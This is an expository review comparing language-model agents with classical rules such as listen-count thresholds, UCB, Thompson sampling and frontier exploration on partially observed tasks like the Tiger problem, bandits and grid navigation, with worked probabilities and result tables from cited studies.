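# Comparing language-model agents with classical heuristics in partially observed sequential decision tasks

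## Hidden-state tasks, rule-based policies and language-model agents

Many tasks require a series of decisions by someone who sees only part of the situation. A shopkeeper orders stock without knowing next week's demand, and a Battleship player fires at ships hidden on the opponent's board. Operations researchers and computer scientists have studied such partially observed tasks for more than half a century and have developed short, hand-written rules for them. These classical heuristics are fixed policies that work without a language model. A base-stock rule tops inventory up to a fixed level, frontier exploration sends a robot to the edge of the map it has so far, and UCB and Thompson sampling spread trials over options with unknown rewards.

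In the 2020s researchers began to give the same tasks to language models, which read the observations as text and answer with an action. Experiments can test whether such an agent does better than the older rules, but a fair comparison is difficult because the two methods start with different information and different help from people.

### The formal model

The standard description of these tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

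- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent sees only the observations, not the state, and tries to collect as much reward as possible, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

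A policy is any rule that chooses the next action based on the history of actions and observations. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Simulated episodes contain random events, such as sensor noise. A seed is a number that fixes these events, so that an experimenter can test two policies under the same random conditions.

Since the state is out of sight, a good policy needs some summary of what the history implies about it. The usual summary is the belief b, a probability for each state given everything observed so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

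b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each next state, given the old belief and the action. The factor O(s′, a, o) then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly computed belief contains all the information in the history about the current state, so an agent that has it gains nothing from rereading the history. They split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which maps beliefs to actions. An agent can make errors in either part. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, apply the same split to language models in grid worlds, measuring separately what an agent believes and whether its actions agree with those beliefs.

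### State, parameters and rules

In a plain POMDP, only the current state is hidden. The agent has the tables T, O and R and must infer which state it is in.

The parameters are often hidden too. For example, a shopkeeper may know that demand is random without knowing its average. An agent can treat an unknown parameter as a component of the state that never changes, and hold a belief over it like any other component. Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* that methods that do this have a larger problem to solve.

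A player facing an unfamiliar video game without a manual does not know the rules, including what the buttons do and what counts as winning. Bayes' rule is of little use until someone or something proposes a list of possible rules to assign probabilities to. General knowledge should help most at this step, where a decision rule written for one known task is least useful.

### The Tiger problem

The textbook example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward of 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent may instead listen, which carries a penalty of 1, does not move the tiger, and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues analyse, opening a door restarts the problem with the tiger behind a random door. In *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023), opening a door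 ends the episode, and the agent also has to learn an unknown parameter over repeated episodes.

At the start, the tiger is behind each door with probability 0.5, and opening either door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" rises to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. This is much worse than listening again, which has a reward of −1. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the belief becomes 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.970, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the two readings cancel and the belief returns to 0.5.

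Each listen multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor, 0.85/0.15, so the order of the readings doesn't matter and the belief depends only on how many more readings favour one side than the other. A counter can therefore replace Bayes' rule. Opening a door has a higher expected immediate pay-off than listening again, which scores −1, once the belief in one side exceeds 0.9. A lead of two readings is the smallest that reaches this threshold. Comparing immediate pay-offs, without considering later moves, therefore gives the rule "listen until one side leads by two, then open the other door". The full planning algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues produces the same rule for the discounted game that restarts.

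In the game that ends when a door opens, the rule is good without being the best. Elementary probability gives these averages, with no discounting and no limit on the number of listens:

| Policy | Average listens | Chance of the safe door | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door at once | 0 | 50% | −45.0 |
| Listen once, then open | 1 | 85% | −7.5 |
| Open at a lead of two | 2.7 | 97.0% | 4.0 |
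| Open at a lead of three | 4.2 | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| Open at a lead of four | 5.7 | 99.9% | 4.2 |
| Full-information oracle | 0 | 100% | 10.0 |

A lead of three is optimal here because the penalty for a mistake is so large. When the game restarts, extra listening also delays the next reward, so a lead of two earns more, about 1.08 per move compared with 0.98 for a lead of three.

The table also shows why a regret figure should be reported with its reference policy. Regret is the reward lost compared with a stated better policy. The lead-of-two rule has a regret of about 1.2 per episode against the lead of three, and of 6.0 against an oracle that sees the tiger. Most of that 6.0 comes from not seeing behind the doors, so no policy that also can't see the tiger could recover that part.

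### Why short rules can compete with planning

Tiger is easy because it has only two states. In general, a policy may need a separate decision for every possible history. Even Tiger, with three actions and two observations, has six continuations per move and more than three quadrillion histories after 20 moves. Planning over beliefs instead of histories is also difficult, because a grid fine enough to cover all beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reviews the theoretical results, which are mostly negative. Even approximately optimal planning is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve it. With an infinite horizon and discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value. Kaelbling and colleagues found in 1998 that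 their exact method became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

Approximate planners can handle much larger problems, for instance by sampling possible futures from a simulator. But they need the simulator or the tables behind it, as well as computing time at every move.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain why short rules do well. If observations are informative, meaning that different beliefs about the state always lead to noticeably different predictions about what the agent will observe, then the error from a wrong starting belief shrinks exponentially fast, and a policy that uses only a short window of recent events can be close to optimal. Listening in Tiger easily meets this condition. The theorem guarantees that a good short-memory policy exists, but not that any particular heuristic is good, and finding such a policy can still take more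 than polynomial time.

However, a policy with too little memory performs very badly. In Tiger, a policy that reacts only to the latest sound picks the safe door at most 85% of the time, so its average reward per door opened is at most −6.5.

### What a rule contains and what a language model brings

The rule "lead by two" is short because its designer has already assumed that there are two sides, that listening is equally reliable on both, that the tiger stays put, and that the accuracy and pay-offs are the ones above. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) notes that an agent should open a door when it is "reasonably certain", but that the required level of certainty does not follow obviously from the rewards. The researchers therefore wrote a rule template, used rule synthesis to find its thresholds, and added by hand only constraints,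 such as equal treatment of the two doors and a minimum confidence of 90% before opening. The best lead also depends on the task. Kaelbling and colleagues report that if listening is right only 65% of the time, the optimal lead is five, whereas a rule that compared only immediate pay-offs would open at four. An operator who kept the old lead of two would open doors at an expected value of about −14.7.

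A language model comes with no such number, but it can read the task description, including one in which the accuracy has changed, and it has general knowledge about doors, tigers and unreliable evidence. How much this helps depends on the task. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) tested many kinds of agent on 37 grid-world tasks, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and a hand-built reference program gets 1. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model with no training on the benchmark, averaged 0.309. A reinforcement-learning method that trained a separate policy for each task and difficulty, using 296 million steps in total, averaged 0.287. General knowledge therefore substituted for a great deal of practice. Both scored far below the reference programs, which had the advantage of an interface for looking up objects and computing paths.

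A language model can understand a task description and still update its beliefs poorly. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) asked models from the open-weight Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families to state their beliefs during games with hidden information. The stated beliefs were closer to the correct probabilities than a uniform guess, but on average farther from them than those of a baseline that never updated. These are not the strongest current models, and the games involve an opponent, which makes the correct belief harder to compute. Training also seems to reduce this weakness. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) used a small Bayesian program to teach a language model. The program tracks a belief and picks the most informative question. On a circuit-decoding task, the trained model reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for the best language model previously reported on that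 task.

### One turn of a language-model agent

A turn begins when the environment returns an observation, say "you hear the tiger on the left". The harness, meaning the software around the model, adds it to the history and builds a prompt from the task description, the legal actions and as much of the history as it keeps. The model generates text. A parser looks for an action in that text, the environment carries it out, and the next observation starts the next turn. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes this loop as a POMDP in which the growing history stands in for the state. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write the resulting policy as

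π(a | h) = Pr[ψ(y) = a], where y is drawn from q(· | φ(h))

Here φ turns the history h into a prompt, q is the language model, y is its reply and ψ is the parser. The policy therefore depends on the prompt construction and the parser as well as the model. In Tiger, the histories "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" imply the same belief but produce different prompts, so the model may respond to them differently. In the protocol of Chattopadhayay and Halder, a malformed reply gets one retry, after which the harness selects the listen action. This default is sensible, but it adds a small piece of hand-written Tiger strategy to the policy.

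Details of the harness can affect scores more than a change of model. Berseth compared a harness that asks only for an action with one that asks for brief reasoning first, and untrained models scored three to ten times as high when asked to reason.

Experimenters also differ in how much help they give the model:

- Zero-shot prompting supplies instructions and nothing else.
- Worked examples add sample episodes or solved decisions to the prompt, and with them some of the knowledge that a rule's author would have used.
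- Tool use lets the model call code, a solver or a search routine while it decides, so that it need not do Bayes' rule in its head.
- Writing a program before play moves the model's work to the start. The model produces code, and the code then takes part in choosing the actions.

Curtis and colleagues tested the last arrangement. Their system shows a language model sample transitions from ten human demonstrations and asks it to write short programs for the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. It checks the programs against the data and returns any failures to the model to fix. A conventional filter then tracks the belief, and a conventional planner picks the moves. On two classic POMDPs, including Tiger, and five grid worlds, this matched or beat every other method tested, including a language model that had the same information but chose each action directly.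 The direct approach sometimes worked but often got stuck in loops. Their "oracle" baseline was a planner with the correct model of the task but no view of the hidden state, so it is a much fairer upper bound than an oracle that can see that state.

### Three questions behind a comparison

People compare rules with language-model agents for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different experiment.

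A manager choosing a policy to deploy needs to compare complete systems, each with the best harness, tools and tuning its makers can provide, and to count running costs. A researcher who wants to know what a model can do unaided needs to give every model the same plain harness, with no solver in it. Someone who wants to know whether a language model adds anything to an existing rule should run the rule alone and then the rule with the model, on the same seeds.

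Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, illustrate the difference between comparing models and comparing complete systems. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same harness, the gap is evidence about the models under that harness. If each model has its own optimised harness, the same scores rank the complete systems, but how much of the gap is due to the models is unknown. They treat robustness, or whether a ranking survives stated changes in conditions, as a separate question that applies to both kinds of comparison.

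Chattopadhayay and Halder ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 40 seeds of a Tiger game in which the agent gets one free reading before its first move. Without further help, the model opened a door immediately in all 40 episodes and chose correctly in 32, for an average return of −12.0. Asking it to keep a written summary of its beliefs changed nothing. When a separate program computed the exact belief and only that was put in the prompt, the model listened 1.45 times on average and chose correctly in 38 episodes. Its average discounted return was 3.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 8.2.

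This is clear evidence that GPT-4o, unaided and with a short prompt, failed at an easy decision, but it is weak evidence about what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do unaided.

The experiment lacks the run that would settle whether the model adds anything. The researchers planned to include two classical planners but dropped both because the cost of model calls limited what they could run. The lead-of-two rule, with the same free reading and the same discount, should be right 97% of the time and earn about 4.5 on average. GPT-4o with a perfect belief tracker therefore did about as well as that rule would have, but 40 episodes are weak evidence. A second run of the same configuration on 25 seeds got 21 right and averaged −9.2. The researchers also prompt the model to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward, which is the comparison that produces the lead-of-two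 rule.

For deployment on Tiger, the rule is clearly the better choice, since it uses no tokens and the assisted agent used about 1,270 per episode. But Tiger is a toy problem, and a person can work out its best rule in an afternoon. On the larger task, a simulated network attack with 64 hidden states, giving the model the exact belief did not clearly improve its return, and there is no similarly obvious rule to compare it with.

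## Language models against standard rules in bandit problems

In a multi-armed bandit, each move both gathers information and acts on it, whereas the Tiger problem has separate moves for each. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The player faces K machines, called arms, and each pays out with its own fixed, unknown probability. In each of T rounds, the player pulls one arm and sees whether it pays.

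The hidden state is the list of K payout probabilities. The player's actions never change it, which makes a bandit simpler than most POMDPs. It is still difficult because each round gives information only about the arm just pulled. Pulling the arm that looks best (exploitation) should earn the most on present evidence, but pulling another (exploration) may reveal a better one. As in Tiger, the player can replace the full history with counts, in this case the number of pulls and payouts for each arm.

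### Greedy choice, UCB and Thompson sampling

Greedy choice pulls every arm once, and from then on always pulls the arm with the highest average so far.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, also starts by pulling every arm once. It then gives each arm the score

average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

and pulls the arm with the highest score. Here t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the player pulls the arm and slowly grows while the player neglects it, so UCB never abandons an arm for good.

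Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout probability. If that distribution starts out uniform, then after s payouts and f failures it is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). In each round the rule draws one value at random from each arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw despite a low average.

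Suppose that arm A has paid 6 times in 10 pulls and arm B once in 2:

| Rule | Arm A | Arm B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| UCB at t = 12 | 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 | 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08 | B |
| Thompson sampling | highest draw 62% of the time | highest draw 38% of the time | usually A |

UCB would keep pulling B until B had failed three more times in a row, then return to A. The size of the bonus can be tuned. With a bonus a quarter as large, UCB would still choose B here but would return to A after a single failure. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) used a UCB variant with a constant tuned to 0.25, while other studies run the rule untuned.

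Greedy choice can settle permanently on the wrong arm. Suppose there are five arms, of which the best succeeds on 60% of pulls and the others on 40%. The best arm fails on its first pull with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others succeeds on its first pull with probability 0.87. If both happen, the best arm's average is zero and some other arm's average will always be higher, so greedy choice never pulls the best arm again. This sequence alone makes greedy choice abandon the best arm in 35% of runs. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically.

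### GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old models. Their hard instance was the five-armed bandit just described. In an easier one with four arms, one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other three 25%. Most runs lasted 100 rounds.

They built 32 prompts from five yes-or-no choices:

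- whether the arms were buttons to press or advertisements to show
- whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore
- whether the model saw the raw list of past rounds or each arm's pull count and average, computed outside the model
- whether it named one arm or gave a probability for each
- whether it could reason step by step before answering

GPT-3.5 had 20 runs per configuration. GPT-4 was slower and about ten times as expensive, so it had 10 runs on a smaller selection of prompts. UCB, Thompson sampling and greedy choice each had 1,000 runs without tuning.

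The most basic prompt presented the arms as buttons and included the raw history, with no hint and no reasoning. In more than 60% of 20 longer runs, each with 500 rounds, GPT-4 with this prompt stopped choosing the best arm early on. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure, meaning that the agent never picks the best arm from some round until the end. Adding rounds can't fix this, because an agent learns nothing more about an arm it has stopped pulling.

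These are some of their results for the hard instance at 100 rounds. The reward column gives the median run's score, scaled so that always pulling a bad arm has an expected score of 0 and always pulling the best arm has 1. "Suffix failures" counts runs with no pulls of the best arm in the second half. "Evenness" is five times the share of pulls that went to the least-used arm, so 1 means all arms were used equally.

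| Policy | Median reward | Suffix failures | Evenness | Rounds with the greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, probabilities as answer | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, averages only | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
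| GPT-4, hint, averages and reasoning | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| The same, with a reminder to reason | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

### Why reward hid the failure

GPT-4 with the basic prompt appears to earn more reward than both standard rules, although it stopped choosing the best arm in half of its runs.

For example, suppose the best arm yields an average reward of 0.6 per round and the bad arms yield 0.4. An agent that locks onto the best arm in half of its runs and onto a bad arm in the other half averages 0.5 per round, however long the game lasts. A rule that spends half of its first 100 pulls on the best arm also averages 0.5 over those pulls. The rule does better only later, when it has moved most of its pulls to the best arm and its average approaches 0.6. In the 2024 experiments, UCB's median score rose from 0.55 at 100 rounds to 0.70 at 200.

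Random payouts also make the comparison harder. Over 100 rounds, they typically move a run's average by about 0.05, a quarter of the gap between a good arm and a bad one. Longer and more numerous runs would solve both problems, but every round needs a call to the model, so 20 runs of 500 rounds require 10,000 calls to test a single prompt.

Suffix failures can be detected in far fewer runs because the standard rules almost never have them. If an agent failed as rarely as UCB, the chance of five or more failures in ten runs would be below one in a million. An agent that picks arms at random has no suffix failures either, so the count has to be combined with the evenness figure, which identifies such agents. When GPT-4 had to answer with probabilities, it never abandoned the best arm, but it kept spreading its pulls almost equally, and in longer runs it earned clearly less than the standard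 rules. Both statistics require knowing which arm is best, so they work in simulations but not in live use.

### What the successful prompt shows

Only one configuration avoided both failures. It combined the hint to explore, the averages computed outside the model, and two requests for step-by-step reasoning, the second at the end of the message. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested it in 40 new runs of 200 rounds each, a sensible check after trying so many prompts. It again did about as well as Thompson sampling, with one suffix failure.

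In this task, the arms' pull counts and average rewards contain all the information in the belief state. The harness supplied both, so it did all the state estimation and GPT-4 only had to choose an arm. UCB chooses an arm from the same numbers with a one-line formula.

Given only the averages, GPT-4 made the greedy choice in 99% of rounds and failed in six out of ten runs. The hint and the reasoning got it to give up some immediate reward for information, which shows a modest ability to explore.

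The need for the averages is less certain than the paper suggests. When the researchers replaced them with the raw history and kept everything else, suffix failures rose from one run in 40 to five in 40. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. But five failures are clearly more than UCB would have, so the version with raw history was still worse than the standard rule.

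### Thompson sampling carried out by language models

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) chose the exploration strategy themselves and had language models carry out its steps, rather than prompting a model to explore and leaving the strategy to it. They used posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many states. The agent draws one plausible version of the task, acts for an episode as if that version were true, then updates its belief. One model writes out the sampled version, a second picks the best action for it, and a third revises a text that describes what the agent knows and how uncertain it is.

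On the same five-armed bandit, with GPT-4o in all three roles, this agent had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because the agent played only 20 runs and the result comes from the best of four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperatures up to 1, the agent often behaved greedily, and the researchers expect regret at those settings to keep growing in longer games. The language model also only imitates drawing from a Beta distribution, which ordinary code does exactly and with very little computation.

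The method makes more sense where the belief is hard to write as a formula. In Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden five-letter word, it explored better than three earlier designs for language-model agents. In a customer-service task, where the agent had to find the cause of a complaint, GPT-4o's list of possible causes sometimes omitted the true one. The researchers fixed this by giving GPT-4o the true cause as one possibility when it wrote the list. The improved result depends on information that a real support agent wouldn't have.

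The strength of the model also matters. GPT-4o failed in RiverSwim, a small test in which the agent must swim against a current to find the large reward. The reasoning model o1-mini matched the classical algorithm on a river of three positions but made planning errors on a longer one.

*Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical algorithm to choose the arms and a language model only to predict their rewards.

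UCB and Thompson sampling are not true upper bounds on performance, because their guarantees concern long-run regret and other policies can beat them over 100 rounds. *DORA Explorer* (2026) nevertheless treats them as upper-bound references rather than competitors, partly because they act directly and need no parser. But the parser is part of the language-model agent being compared.

### Separating exploration from exploitation errors

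An agent can score low because it never found the good option or because it found it and failed to use it. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates these two losses by calculating what a perfect exploiter could have earned from the agent's discoveries. The gap between that amount and the best possible reward is the loss from poor exploration, and the rest of the agent's shortfall is the loss from poor exploitation.

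Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, classify single moves instead. Their agents uncover a grid map as they move through it, looking for tasks, some of which require others first. At each step, a program lists the useful destinations. If no known task is ready to complete, the useful destinations are the unvisited cells next to explored ones, and the agent has to explore. If the final task is ready, its location is the only useful destination, and the agent has to exploit. In most other situations, either is acceptable. A move is an error if it brings the agent closer to no useful destination or adds to needless circling through cells it has already visited. The program doesn't need a model of an ideal strategy because it flags only moves that no sensible strategy would include.

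Across 13 models, the exploration error rate strongly predicted success (R² = 0.947, using the logarithm of the error rate), while the exploitation error rate barely predicted it (R² = 0.006). Part of this follows from the design, because an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. The rates also depend on each agent's route and come from only three seeds, so they are more useful for describing behaviour than for ranking models. Because all 13 agents are language models, the result doesn't show how a simple search rule would have done.

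Prompts and harnesses still made a large difference in the experiment. Adding a one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%, and adding one to exploit lowered it to 50%. Giving the model an organised record of the map and tasks raised the rate to 93%. As with the averages in 2024, this last improvement came from bookkeeping outside the model.

### What newer models have changed

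The models that failed in 2024 may have misread the history, or they may have read it correctly and explored too little. Newer models have largely stopped misreading the history in simple bandits. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, showed models raw histories from five-armed bandits and asked for the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, but GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, was right every time. Always picking that arm is the greedy strategy, though, and a bandit player also needs to explore.

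Progress in choosing what to sample seems slower. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (2026) compared people and many current models with optimal policies on a task that separates collecting evidence from interpreting it. Extended reasoning greatly improved how models interpreted evidence but only slightly improved their choice of what to sample. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* reports more favourable results for models that reason before answering. They explored about as much as people in a simple bandit with fixed payouts, but adapted less well than people when the payouts changed over time.

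The all-or-nothing pattern of 2024 persists in some later models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), three models chose between two partners 50 times per run. Over 30 runs, the number of times they chose a given partner clustered near 0 and 50, while UCB's counts clustered around a sensible split. At least one of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and old. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek two arms with identical rewards. At one setting, DeepSeek chose each arm half the time on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5, so it must have stuck to one arm in nearly every run. People had a standard deviation of 0.18. Total reward could not show this difference because both arms gave the same rewards.

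In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) found a different cause of poor exploration. They simulated laboratory campaigns in which an agent with a fixed budget either tests a new candidate or repeats a noisy test of an old one. The agent is scored on its final pick rather than on rewards along the way. On an artificial set of candidates, all five models ended with a worse pick than a basic scripted strategy. Three of the five spent most of their budget on repeats, apparently because they ran out of new candidates worth trying. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, and on real protein data it led two of them to make much better picks. The agents had no tools, so the result doesn't apply to a system that can write and run its own search program.

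*When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on ordinary bandit games until they performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, including in games six times as long as those in training. This supports Krishnamurthy and colleagues' suggestion that better exploration might require training, though a few lines of code already perform about as well.

### Contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit, the player sees some information before each pull, such as a user's age and interests. The payouts depend on this information, so a count and an average per arm are no longer enough. LinUCB, the usual extension of UCB, fits a linear regression for each arm and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

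Krishnamurthy and colleagues warned that their successful prompt might not carry over to such tasks, and so far they have been right. Harris and Slivkins gave models a history of contexts and rewards and asked them to choose the best arm in a new context. The GPT-5 models beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but none matched linear regression. That was unsurprising in the first test, where rewards followed a linear formula. In a second test, the contexts were described in words and the rewards were not linear. Regression chose correctly only about 70% of the time there, but it still beat every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o they tried. Shortening the history to the most similar past cases helped the models in some tests, but they still did worse than regression.

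Letting GPT-4 run code on the linear task raised its performance above that of GPT-5.2 without code, but it also raised the experiment's cost from a few dollars to about $70 and its running time from under five minutes to over six hours. The researchers could not give the GPT-5 models the same tool at the time. A late-2026 agent that can run code could fit the regression itself, so these results are evidence about models working unaided.

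*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) reports a better outcome for language models. On one non-linear task, LinUCB failed to learn at all, while the regret of the language-model agents levelled off. The two studies used different payout functions, and a linear rule can be nearly right for some functions but useless for others. CGP-UCB, a classical method that can fit curves, is a fairer comparison on such tasks. The best language-model agents also beat CGP-UCB. In these agents, the model estimated the value of each arm instead of choosing an arm directly.

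The clearest gain from a language model comes before the first pull, when there are too many arms to try. Harris and Slivkins used small models to suggest ten films for a user out of 1,682, then ran UCB on those ten for 1,000 rounds. UCB earned a total reward of 735 with Mistral-7B's suggestions, compared with 570 with ten random films. The model can use a film's title to draw on information about the film, which UCB cannot do. However, the baselines were weak. One picked films at random and another took one from each genre, but neither used other people's ratings, which any ordinary recommendation system would use.

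## Exploring and crossing an unknown grid map

An agent on an unknown map has to travel to a place to learn what is there, whereas a bandit player can pull any arm at any time. If the agent guesses wrong, it also has to travel back. Researchers usually test this on a grid of square cells, some of which are walls. The agent sees only the cells around it, and the layout of the rest is the hidden state. In an exploration task, the agent tries to reveal the whole map. In a navigation task, it tries to reach a given position by a short route.

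### Classical rules for unknown maps

Frontier-based exploration, which the roboticist Brian Yamauchi introduced in 1997, repeats four steps:

1. Mark each known free cell that touches an unknown cell. These cells are the frontier.
2. Find the frontier cell with the shortest route through known free cells.
3. Move along that route and add whatever comes into view to the map.
4. Start again, and stop when the robot can reach no frontier cell.

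The usual rule for navigation is optimistic:

1. Assume that every unknown cell is free.
2. Compute the shortest route to the goal under that assumption.
3. Follow it until the robot arrives or discovers a wall on the route.
4. Add the wall to the map and return to step 2.

The D* Lite algorithm makes step 2 fast. Koenig and Likhachev designed it in _D* Lite_ (2002) for large terrains, where computing each new route from scratch can take minutes. It searches backwards from the goal and stores each cell's distance to the goal, so most stored distances stay correct as the robot moves. It also keeps a check value for each cell, equal to one more than the smallest stored distance among the cell's neighbours.

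When the robot finds a wall, the check values of the cells beside it can change. Suppose a cell has a stored distance of 4 because the next cell on the route has 3. If that next cell turns out to be a wall and the other neighbours have stored distances of 5, the cell's check value rises to 6. D* Lite puts every cell whose two values differ into a queue. It corrects the cells on the most promising routes first and passes the changes on to their neighbours. It stops once it has the robot's new shortest route, without correcting the rest of the map.

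On a grid of a few hundred cells, this saving hardly matters. Rerunning an ordinary breadth-first search after each discovery takes only a few lines of code and finds equally short routes.

Neither rule can get stuck in a loop, because each move brings the robot one cell closer to its target unless it discovers something new, and a finite map has a limited amount to discover. According to *Fast Replanning (Incremental Heuristic Search)*, IDM Lab's project page on the work of Koenig's group, the optimistic rule's worst-case travel distance is close to optimal.

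### Nine language models on three maps

Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on both tasks, using three fixed maps of 19 by 21 cells. Easy has a single barrier, Medium has an S-shaped channel with dead-end bays, and Hard is a maze with several branches. The agent receives a view of the 5×5 window around itself, and cells stay on the map once revealed. It always receives its own position and, in the navigation task, the goal's position. An attempt ends after 400 steps.

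At each step the model reads the current map and its last move, then answers with up, down, left or right. It is not allowed to write code or use tools. All models receive the same prompt, either alone (zero-shot) or with five examples (five-shot). The examples show one move in each direction and one collision with a wall, so they demonstrate the controls more than any strategy.

The navigation results are listed zero-shot first, then five-shot. Each entry gives the success rate, followed in brackets by the average number of steps in successful attempts.

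| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path on the full map | 26 steps | 25 steps | 24 steps |
| GPT-5 | 100% (26); 100% (26) | 100% (48); 100% (44) | 100% (32); 100% (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% (29); 100% (28) | 100% (52); 100% (46) | 100% (43); 100% (40) |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% (60); 100% (28) | 0%; 0% | 100% (56); 100% (50) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% (106); 100% (37) | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% |
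| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% (60); 38% (91) | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% (189); 31% (160) | 0%; 8% (183) | 30% (207); 54% (123) |
| Mistral-Large | 0%; 23% (149) | 0%; 0% | 0%; 15% (168) |
| QwQ-32B | 0%; 8% (195) | 0%; 31% (122) | 0%; 15% (114) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0%; 8% (93) | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% |
| Random moves | 8% (282) | 3% (316) | 8% (283) |

Sandfuchs and colleagues report 13 attempts per condition. That fits the five-shot figures, but a zero-shot success rate of exactly 30% is impossible with 13 attempts and suggests there were 10. Their discussion also gives shortest paths of 24 for Medium and 26 for Hard, but these values don't change the overall comparison.

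Only GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, succeeded on all three maps. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are also reasoning models, mostly failed. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the conclusion Sandfuchs and colleagues draw, which is that reasoning-tuned models navigate reliably and that this training matters more than size. They also consider it plausible that the three best models, all from OpenAI, were trained on related tasks.

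In the exploration task, the score is the average share of the map that the agent revealed:

| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100%; 100% | 100%; 100% | 89%; 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100%; 100% | 99.5%; 99.9% | 59%; 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99%; 100% | 99%; 100% | 63%; 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40%; 61% | 17%; 44% | 21%; 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35%; 41% | 16%; 19% | 16%; 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44%; 38% | 42%; 46% | 43%; 52% |
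| Mistral-Large | 30%; 37% | 29%; 40% | 29%; 41% |
| QwQ-32B | 43%; 66% | 23%; 68% | 26%; 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53%; 58% | 23%; 24% | 29%; 30% |
| Random moves | 54% | 46% | 36% |

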